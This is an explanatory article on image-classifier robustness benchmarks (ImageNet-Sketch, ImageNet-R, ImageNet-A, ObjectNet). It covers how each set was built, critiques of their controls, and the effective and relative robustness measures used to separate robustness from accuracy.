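
### What a sketch removes and adds

A black-and-white sketch leaves out colour, much of the texture and often the background. Some texture can remain as shading or drawn fur, which may be why AlexNet classified the Afghan hound as a mop.

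Sketches also contain things that photographs don't, such as a black line around the object. In *The Sketchy Database*, Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues (2016) describe how people caricature parts of an object (big ears on an elephant), give animals human features (a smiling spider) or simplify them (stick-figure limbs). Other people can usually still understand these drawings. A classifier could therefore fail on a sketch because it relied on texture, or because it never learned what drawn lines represent.

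In 2019 the usual explanation was that the networks relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had made composite images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and found that convolutional networks tended to name the texture while people named the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in these composites also included colour and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

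Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% after the researchers cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness also depends on training.

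The comparison between cues is less reliable than the comparison with people because, by the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A stronger texture filter might have lowered accuracy more. Still, sketching also changes local shape, for instance when an eye becomes a dot, so a low score on ImageNet-Sketch can't be attributed to texture alone.

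### Is failing on sketches a failure at the original task?

The argument for expecting classifiers to recognise drawings is based on human vision. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, and that some other primates can recognise them too. Wang and colleagues argue that the larger structure of an image determines its class, which would mean that a network that identifies teapots only by their glaze hasn't learned what a teapot is.

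ImageNet's instructions to annotators, quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues, were "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 1.2% of the training images are renditions anyway, or 0.4% by a stricter criterion. With so few drawings, little in training pushes a network to rely on outlines rather than textures when both predict the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PAR can lower accuracy on ordinary images if the local patterns it suppresses are good evidence of the class.

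A perfect score on ImageNet-Sketch is not a sensible target, because a black-and-white sketch may not contain enough information to identify some classes. The class list on Hugging Face includes orange and lemon, red fox and grey fox, toy, miniature and standard poodles, and "red wine". AlexNet labelled one drawing of red wine "goblet". Wang and colleagues attribute this mistake to AlexNet's focus on local patterns, although they note that the picture does contain part of a goblet.

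A model's failure on sketches is better described as a failure to recognize classes in another style than as a failure to classify photographs. Comparing models with people is also somewhat unfair, since most people have seen drawings since childhood. The failure is serious for a search engine whose users upload drawings, but may be harmless in a program that only receives photographs.

### ImageNet-R

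ImageNet-R covers many more styles than ImageNet-Sketch but only 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that people rarely depict (pictures of strawberries were easier to find than pictures of radiators) and classes that annotators could not tell apart in a drawing, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers. They combined class names with words for styles, such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo", "sculpture" and "plush object", and searched mainly on Flickr. From the results for a query such as "lighthouse cartoon", crowd workers used a modified version of the ImageNet-V2 interface to pick out the renditions of lighthouses. Graduate students then removed images with wrong or multiple labels.

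ImageNet-R also includes the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except the faulty ones. Because the two test sets share some images, a model's improvements on them are not independent.

The boundary between a photograph and a rendition is also not always clear. A plush toy is a rendition of an animal, but an image of the toy is a photograph with real fabric and shadows. Mayilvahanan and colleagues generally count an image as natural if it has fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified. By this rule, they found that at least 5% of the images in several well-known test sets belonged to the opposite group, and they name ImageNet-R as one of the clearest cases. Natural images probably make a set of renditions easier for a model trained on photographs. However, this rule is only one way to divide the images, and the ImageNet-R team counted a toy as a rendition whatever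 its texture.

The "renditions" in ImageNet-R also cover several styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports experiments with CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. Adding clip art and paintings to its training data helped it a lot with sketches. Adding infographics or quick doodles did little and sometimes slightly lowered its score, even though a doodle seems closer to a sketch than a painting does. An average over ImageNet-R can therefore hide large differences between styles.

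### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, running a model on a large pool of images and keeping those it got wrong. They wanted to remove images that a classifier can label correctly using a simple spurious feature. Filtering ImageNet's own test set would have left some classes with no images, so they downloaded new ones from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites.

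They chose 200 classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They avoided classes that overlap (bee and honeycomb), that often serve as backgrounds (valley), or that had changed since 2012 (iPod). The filtering then went as follows:

1. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each image. If either network got any crop right, the image was out.
2. An image was also out if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which removed near misses.
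3. To keep one common mistake from dominating, the team let each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, appear at most 15 times on the shortlist.
4. Graduate students picked clear images that showed only one of the classes.

For ImageNet-A's dragonfly class, the team started with 81,413 images. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could appear left 1,452. Students then chose 80, though they could have found hundreds more. Their review matters because a mislabeled image also looks like a mistake by the network. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of the final images correctly.

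Many of the networks' errors seemed to come from the objects' surroundings. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. They classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The filtered images are hard for networks other than the two used in the filter. A ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and other designs also did badly.

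| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on about ten times as many labelled images | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet | 14.6% |
| DeiT-small, a vision transformer, which uses no convolutions | 19.0% |
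| DeiT-base, a larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

All of these are far below the 90% or more usual on ImageNet images of the same classes. Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't help either. After the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the images, the model still got less than 2% of the rest right.

### Why the scores form a knee

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet images of the same 200 classes and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A, compared with about one point on ImageNet-V2.

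A simplified case shows where the bend comes from. Suppose a ResNet-50 gets 900 out of 1,000 photographs right, and a filter keeps the 100 it gets wrong. Suppose also that models differ only in how far they get along the same scale from easy to hard. A weaker model with 850 correct answers then solves only images that ResNet-50 also solves. The filter has thrown all of those away, so the weaker model scores zero on what is left. A stronger model with 910 correct answers solves the same 900 and ten more. All ten are in the filtered set, so a gain of one point on the full pool becomes a gain of ten points there. If a₀ is the accuracy of the filtering model and a is that of another model, then

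filtered accuracy = 0 if a ≤ a₀, and (a − a₀)/(1 − a₀) if a > a₀

The slope above the knee is 1/(1 − a₀), which is 10 when a₀ is 90%. Taori and colleagues found a similar slope, although ImageNet-A's makers used a stricter filter, took images from other websites and chose the final images by hand.

The knee also depends on models making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a model with 85% accuracy on the full pool would also classify about 85% of the filtered images correctly, and there would be no knee. The near-chance scores of weaker models are therefore evidence that image classifiers of the time mostly failed on the same images.

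### Difficulty defined by one model

ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A because the filter removed images it classified correctly, so the low score is not a finding about ResNet-50. For the same reason, its drop of about 90 points can't be compared with the 12-point drop on ImageNet-V2 as a measure of the size of a shift. The score also doesn't show how often a classifier will fail in use, because the 80 dragonfly images are only about one in a thousand of those the team downloaded. Later descriptions can obscure how the images were chosen. Fan and colleagues, for example, describe them as ones that "high-accuracy ImageNet models" get wrong, without naming ResNet-50.

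Rapid progress on an adversarially filtered test set is also easy to misread, because a modest general improvement in models produces a large jump in scores. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a language test of common sense that Zellers and colleagues built with adversarial filtering. The best model at the time scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a specific class of existing models.

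ImageNet-A is also difficult for networks that weren't used to select its images, including vision transformers. It is a useful collection of mistakes that classifiers shared around 2020, and it can still distinguish stronger newer models from weaker ones. But comparing another model with ResNet-50 on it is unfair, because the selection removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, but not every image that another model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have classified correctly.

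Progress on ImageNet-A also doesn't reliably carry over to renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of artworks cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5% but added only 0.13 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images barely changed the error on ImageNet-R (62.8%) but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by nine points. Part of that gain may reflect better accuracy on ordinary photographs. The same kind of pretraining also lowered error on ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes from 7.9% to 7.0%, and just above the knee, where ImageNet-A accuracy starts to climb steeply, an improvement of that size can add several points on ImageNet-A.

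## How was ObjectNet built, and what do its controls show?

The test sets described so far mostly consist of pictures that were already online. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues commissioned new photographs. They wanted controls that would stop a classifier from guessing an object from its surroundings or its usual pose. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet. The controls probably explain part of this loss, but it's hard to say how much, because the photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways.

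### Photographing objects to order

The researchers began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move (such as beds), unsafe, private, alive or confusing (people disagreed about what an armband is). They dropped another 52 that were too rare, such as golf clubs. Of the 313 classes left, 113 also appear in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk chose an object they had at home from a list of ten. They photographed it in an assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), from an assigned camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and in one of 50 assigned rotations. Rotations are hard to describe in words, so an app on the worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual pose to the required one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker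 lined up the real object with it, holding it or propping it up if necessary. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. Except for forks and spoons, they saw no example pictures, because these might have led them to pick similar-looking objects.

The researchers chose the room, angle and rotation at random for every class, so none of them should help a model identify the class. They also recorded all three for each image, so users of the dataset can compare a model's accuracy across rooms, angles and rotations.

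### Rejected images and uncontrolled differences

Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The most common problem, in 23% of the images, was that workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers removed these images because models classify them very easily. A better reason to remove them is that they don't show an object in the assigned room and pose. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have photographed objects against the same backgrounds. In about 10%, the object was in the wrong kind of room, or the image showed a face or other private information. Some images had more than one of these problems.

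Reviewers were told to reject an image only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would keep pictures that people find hard. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, kept only pictures that enough workers recognised. Since less recognisable pictures are harder for models too, this difference alone could lower scores on ObjectNet.

The instructions did not control the lighting, the clutter, the exact spot in the room or whether a hand was holding the object. Workers rotated clothes but arranged the folds as they liked. Pose still depends somewhat on class because some objects are harder to rotate than others. Colour and material also depend somewhat on class. All the objects are moderately sized and found indoors. The paper describes no quotas for workers' countries or incomes.

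### Safeguards against training on the test

When training and test images come from one collection, they can share quirks that a large network learns but people don't notice. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to update the parameters of any model.

Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove before testing. The border marks the picture as a test image, so anyone who suspects a leak can check by reverse image search whether it has ended up in a training set. Barbu and colleagues were thinking of a popular dataset of bird photographs that turned out to overlap with ImageNet. The border makes leaks easier to trace but can't prevent them, and this limitation matters more for models trained on web-scale data.

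### How far accuracy fell

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. These classes contain 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images. One ObjectNet class can correspond to several ImageNet classes, so the usual scoring method, described in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), counts a model's first guess as correct if it matches any of them.

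The paper reports a "40-45%" drop, which must mean percentage points rather than a share of the original accuracy. ResNet-152 scores about 78% on ImageNet, so losing 40–45% of that accuracy would leave it with 43–47%, but it scored 29% on ObjectNet. The comparison uses ImageNet images of the same 113 classes, which were only slightly harder than the average class. Top-5 accuracy fell by about as much.

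Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap between their scores on the two sets had not begun to narrow by 2018. The researchers concluded that larger changes to network design might be necessary. By 2025, several models had closed most or all of the gap.

### Do the controls explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the loss in accuracy to the controls, and their main evidence is how ResNet-152's accuracy varied with them. They ranked the four rooms within each class by the network's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. The gap between the best and worst ranks was 15 percentage points for rooms, and the same procedure gave 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They argue that accuracy would be fairly even if these settings made no difference.

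That would be true with unlimited images, but with so few, ranking produces a gap even when a setting has no effect. Suppose a class has 164 images, the average for the shared classes, and the network's true accuracy is 29% in every room. Each room then has about 41 images, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. On average, the best of the four rooms will score nearly 15 points above the worst. For three viewpoints, the gap is about 10 points. These figures are slightly too high for the real dataset, because chance matters less in classes that the network nearly always or nearly never gets right. Still, most of the reported gap for rooms, and perhaps more than half of the gap for viewpoints, could be due to chance. The rotation figure is harder to check, since a class has only about three images for each of the 50 rotations, and some classes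 are missing some rotations.

This is the same kind of error as matching ImageNet-V2 to ImageNet on noisy votes. One could detect it in a similar way, by ranking the rooms on half of the images and measuring the gap on the other half.

Even at face value, the three gaps are too small to explain the whole drop. They add up to 50 points, but each gap is the difference between the best and worst settings, while the 29% score is an average over all settings. If that average lies about halfway between best and worst, using the best setting for each control would add about 25 points. Barbu and colleagues write that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing settings, but they give no figure. Selecting settings by the network's score also favours those where it scored well by chance.

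Their other evidence comes from fine-tuning, a one-time exception to their ban on training on ObjectNet. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, which uses features from the earlier layers to assign classes.

| ObjectNet images per class used for training | Accuracy on the 113 shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

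Kornblith, Shlens and Le found that training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets, compared with only ten points on ObjectNet. The comparison is loose, because the ObjectNet experiment used classes the network had already been trained on, while the other datasets contained more that was new to it. Still, the small gain makes some simple explanations for the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet less likely, such as an unfamiliar tint from phone cameras, which a few examples might have corrected. But fine-tuning would also help little if the objects were small, badly lit, surrounded by clutter or wrongly labelled, so the result doesn't show that ObjectNet's controls caused the drop.

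A more direct test would have been to ask the same workers to also photograph the same objects in their usual places and poses. The difference between the two sets of photos would show the effect of the controls, with the camera, lighting and object held constant.

### Isolating the object

Barbu and colleagues call their classifiers "object detectors", although detection normally means finding the objects in a scene as well as naming them. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that this confusion of the two tasks affects the results. ImageNet photographs often show a single object up close, while many ObjectNet photographs include other things in the room. If a classifier names one of those other things, the benchmark counts the answer as an error, even though the thing is in the photograph.

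To measure this effect, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images and ran six networks on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores for full images. The original code was unavailable, so Borji also ran the networks on the full images and got lower scores than the published ones, possibly because the original team had averaged predictions over altered copies of each image. Compared with these lower scores, accuracy on the boxed objects was 20 to 30 points higher. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

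Borji's longer version of the analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), concludes that ObjectNet is still much harder than ImageNet. Even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. The true gap may be larger, because this estimate compares boxed ObjectNet images with full ImageNet images, and boxes might raise ImageNet scores too.

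The experiment can't show whether clutter caused the part of the loss that the boxes recovered, because cropping to a box has other effects. It removes most of the background, which is one of the things ObjectNet controls, and the object becomes larger when the cropped picture is scaled up to the network's input size. The two papers also describe the photographs differently. Barbu and colleagues say that objects are rarely hidden and that many backgrounds are not very cluttered, while Borji found many objects partly covered by the hand holding them. Neither measured the amount of clutter.

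An object's surroundings can hurt a network's performance even when it was trained on images that include them. Borji trained three copies of a small network on 700 images from ten classes of another dataset, COCO. The copy that saw full images scored 66.9%, the one that saw only the box around each object scored 78%, and the one that saw objects cut out along their outlines scored 80.3%. With so few training images, these results may be better evidence about learning from little data than about large models.

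While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed a few wrong labels and objects that are very hard for people to recognise, such as a tennis racket and a shovel. Some classes are easy to confuse, like envelope and letter. The papers give no error rate, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from faulty labels.

### How hard are the images for people?

In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven annotators scored about 95%. The images they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of an object or views that hid its shape. However, the annotators were asked to say which objects were present in the scene, so anyone who listed several had more chances to include the right one than a classifier scored on top-1 accuracy, which gets one guess.

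Several of ObjectNet's creators later ran a larger and better-matched experiment, reported in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They took 2,500 images each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering the same 50 classes, and cropped them around the object. Participants saw each image for between 17 and 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. They then saw a pattern, meant to interrupt further visual processing, and chose one of 50 class names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most participants recognised it.

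After removing faulty images and trials, the team had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images. ImageNet and ObjectNet had almost the same mix of easy and hard images. Twelve people who took the test in a laboratory, on a sample of 200 images, were nearly always right when they had 10 seconds to look. Models did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the gap was larger for images that people needed longer to recognise. CLIP models came closest to the human pattern.

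These results suggest that the loss remaining after cropping is mostly due to weaknesses in the models, not unrecognisable photographs. They provide little evidence about the loss on full images, because cropping removed the clutter that Borji had identified as a problem. The participants also chose from 50 classes that the researchers had picked to be dissimilar, which is easier than choosing from ImageNet's 1,000.

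### Changing only the pose

With computer-generated images, researchers can rotate an object without changing anything else. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 detailed 3D models, including a fire engine, a park bench and a table lamp, at many angles and on several backgrounds. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. All 38 networks in the study did worse on the rotated objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaging 29.5. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned by 90 degrees.

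This is strong evidence that pose alone can cause losses as large as ObjectNet's, at least for objects rotated through the full range of angles. But on real objects that people had filmed while walking around them, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNet-V2 images of the same classes. Abbas and Deny suggest that people walking around an object don't see it from every unusual angle. A bench filmed this way, for example, never appears upside down.

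They also tested several changes together. For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and rescaled was close to the product of the two separate accuracies. For example, a network that gets 80% right after rotation and 70% right after rescaling would get about 56% right after both, so moderate effects can combine into a large loss. If ObjectNet's three controls multiply in the same way, and if their reported gaps are real, using the best room, rotation and viewpoint would raise ResNet-152 from 29% to about 62%. This 33-point gain is larger than the 25 points from simple addition, but smaller than the 40 to 45 points that the network lost.

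Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and networks 3D models without any background and asked them to choose between two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
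| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with unlimited time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, taking about two seconds on average. With only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers but made different mistakes. The classifiers agreed with one another more than with people, and all of them mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs extra processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose, and that these classifiers have no equivalent because they process every image in a fixed number of steps.

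The classifiers' average is lower than it would be for randomly chosen poses. As with ImageNet-A, the researchers used a network to select images, and it had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. On the rotated images that the network classified correctly, the five classifiers scored 80%, while people were still almost perfect. So people do outperform these classifiers, but by less than the table suggests. By 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, but other models that process both text and images did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 62.5% on rotated objects.

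### ObjectNet scores in 2025

The best classifiers now score about three times as high on ObjectNet as ResNet-152 did. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a family of models trained on captioned images and videos. The largest scores 88.2% zero-shot, meaning that it matched images to written class names without training on ImageNet's labels. Training on videos raised its ObjectNet score by 1.1 points, from 87.1%, but its ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. The gain was larger on ObjectNet perhaps because videos show objects from changing angles.

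Other recent scores come from training a classifier on ImageNet on top of an existing network, without changing the network. *DINOv3* (2025) reports such scores for its own model, which learned from images without captions or labels, and for several other models. Three models have both kinds of score.

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, trained classifier | ObjectNet, trained classifier |
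|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 83.8% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | – | – | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 87.3% | 66.4% |

The ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes, including the many dog breeds, while the ObjectNet figures cover only household objects, so the higher zero-shot scores on ObjectNet don't mean that its images have become easier than ImageNet's. Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 is more informative. They differ by about one point on ImageNet but by almost 13 on ObjectNet, so ObjectNet can still separate models that score nearly the same on ImageNet.

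For each of the three models with both kinds of score, the classifier trained on ImageNet does about four points better than the zero-shot version on ImageNet, but 8 to 10 points worse on ObjectNet. One possible reason is that the trained classifier learns to use the typical backgrounds and poses in ImageNet, which ObjectNet was designed to remove. But the scores come from different papers, with different image sizes for two of the models. Differences in scoring could also contribute, since choosing among the 113 shared classes, for example, is easier than choosing among all 1,000. Separating these explanations would require running both versions of a model on the same images with the same list of possible answers.

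## How is robustness separated from accuracy?

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are easy to compare on ObjectNet because they score almost the same on ImageNet, but most pairs of models differ on both test sets. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted images because it is more accurate in general, but the shift lowers its accuracy by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

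Ranking models by the size of the drop doesn't work either. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on both test sets, so its drop is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ImageNet-R on a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to make it fail. Its accuracy fell 43.5 points between photographs and renditions, while an ordinary ResNet-50's fell 56. But it recognised only 31.4% of the renditions, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary network. Its drop was smaller only because it started from 74.9% on photographs instead of 92.1%.

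### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues instead compare a model with ordinary models of the same accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model that scores x on the standard set. The effective robustness of f is how far it exceeds that expectation:

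ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is. The second measure, relative robustness, applies to a model f′ that somebody made by adding a robustness method to an existing model f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method needs a positive value on both measures. The trend that Recht and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2, where new accuracy is about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2, can serve as a simple β to show why. It predicts that a model with 80% on ImageNet should score 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. In the following invented example, a model gets exactly these scores and three teams then try to improve it.

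| Change to the model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Expected on ImageNet-V2 | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | – |
| Team A | 82% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 | +2.2 |
| Team B | 70% | 62.0% | 57.5% | +4.5 | −6.6 |
| Team C | 80% | 71.0% | 68.6% | +2.4 | +2.4 |

Team A has made a better classifier, but its gain on the shifted images is what any model with 82% accuracy would show. Team B's model does unusually well on the shifted images for its accuracy, but the original model still gets more of them right. Only Team C has made the model both more robust and more accurate on the shifted images.

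The formula predicts that ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on ImageNet, will score 66.7% on ImageNet-V2. It scores 67.0%, so its effective robustness is about 0.3 points. Taori and colleagues, who fitted their baseline more carefully, report 0.27. If the shifted test set in their opening example were ImageNet-V2, the model with 80% accuracy on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one would have a ρ of +6.4 points, and the model with 90% and 76% would have −3.7.

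### Fitting the baseline

Taori and colleagues fit β only to their 78 standard models, meaning networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set alone, without any method intended to improve robustness. Including the robust models would shift the fit towards them and hide part of the effect it is used to measure.

They first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. They then fit a straight line to the converted scores:

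logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

To get ρ in percentage points, they convert the line's prediction back into an accuracy and subtract it from the model's score. The logit scale stretches changes near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on this scale, while one from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, adds 0.75. They chose this scale because it gave the best linear fits of those they tried. Recht and colleagues had preferred the probit scale for the same reason, and the two scales have nearly the same shape.

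The choice of scale makes little difference in the middle of the range but matters for the best models. A logit line drawn through two of the networks in the ImageNet-V2 study, AlexNet and PNASNet, agrees with the simple formula at 80% on ImageNet, where both predict 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. At 90%, the simple formula predicts 79.7% and the logit line 82.0%, so a model that scored 81% on ImageNet-V2 would be above one baseline and below the other. The simple formula is also inaccurate at the extremes, since it predicts 90.8% for a perfect classifier and a negative accuracy for any model below 18% on ImageNet. The choice of scale matters more now than in 2019 because the best models now score close to 90% on ImageNet, higher than any network Recht and colleagues used.

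### How to run the evaluation

An evaluator first restricts ImageNet to the classes it shares with the shifted test set. The baseline β must use the same classes, so each test set needs its own β.

Evaluators must then map the model's answers onto the test set's labels. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues ignored the model's scores for ImageNet classes with no counterpart in the test set and took the highest-scoring remaining class as its answer. Where one label covers several ImageNet classes, any of them should count as correct.

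Taori and colleagues also cropped two pixels from each side of the ObjectNet pictures to remove the red border. For ImageNet-V2, they used a copy saved with JPEG settings similar to those of the original ImageNet files, because compression alone can noticeably change a model's accuracy. The model then classifies both sets of images without further training.

Finally, the result needs an error estimate. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, this is ±0.9 points on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2 and ±2.7 points on a test set of 1,109 images, the size of one of the video sets below. Team C's 2.4 points would therefore be convincing on ImageNet-V2 but not on the smaller set. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because a sample that happens to be hard lowers both scores.

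Effective robustness also varies with training. The collection includes two ordinary ResNet-50s that score 76.13% and 76.14% on ImageNet, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is −0.77 and −0.36 points. Standard networks of other designs range from about −0.9 to +1.0. A single model with an effective robustness of half a point on ImageNet-V2 is therefore not evidence that a method works.

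### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic distortions of various strengths. The models included the 78 standard models, 86 that used a robustness method and 30 trained on substantially more data. The natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

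The baseline fitted most of these sets well. Its r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for single frames from YTBB-Robust. The authors suggest that the YTBB-Robust fit is looser because its categories don't match ImageNet's classes well and because the video sets are small. ImageNet-A needed two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, because its filtering produces a knee.

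With the baseline subtracted, very little robustness remained on ImageNet-V2. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Network | Special feature | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (standard) | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.6% | −1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix, which randomly combines simple distortions | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 62.4% | +0.5 |
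| ResNet-50 | Trained only on pictures repainted in artistic styles | 60.2% | +1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million extra images, with self-training | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million extra images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | The full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 |

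None of the robustness methods in the table has much effect. The network trained on repainted pictures has a positive ρ, but it resembles Team B's model. By the simple formula, the network would score about 48% on ImageNet-V2, roughly 15 points below an ordinary ResNet-50.

More training data helped in several cases, but not reliably. Of two networks trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one did no better than expected, and the other dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, only slightly less than the expected 8.6. The ResNet-152 with the highest ρ in the table should score only about as well on ImageNet-V2 as the standard ResNet-152, because it is two points less accurate on ImageNet.

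To test whether the quantity of data matters by itself, Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet. They cut the images per class by factors of 2 to 32 in some runs and reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 in others. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line, so ρ didn't change. These experiments used only subsets of ImageNet, so they don't rule out a benefit from larger or more varied datasets. A baseline fitted to ImageNet-trained models also becomes harder to interpret when the training data come from elsewhere.

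### Neighbouring video frames

The two video sets show most clearly why ρ and τ can have opposite signs. Shankar and colleagues built them to test whether a classifier's answer stays correct as a video plays. Each item has one anchor frame and up to 20 nearby frames that people judged to look similar to it. In the stricter of the two tests, a model gets credit only if it classifies every frame correctly. Taori and colleagues used accuracy on the anchor frames alone as acc₁ and this worst-case accuracy as acc₂, so ρ measures how steady a model is from frame to frame.

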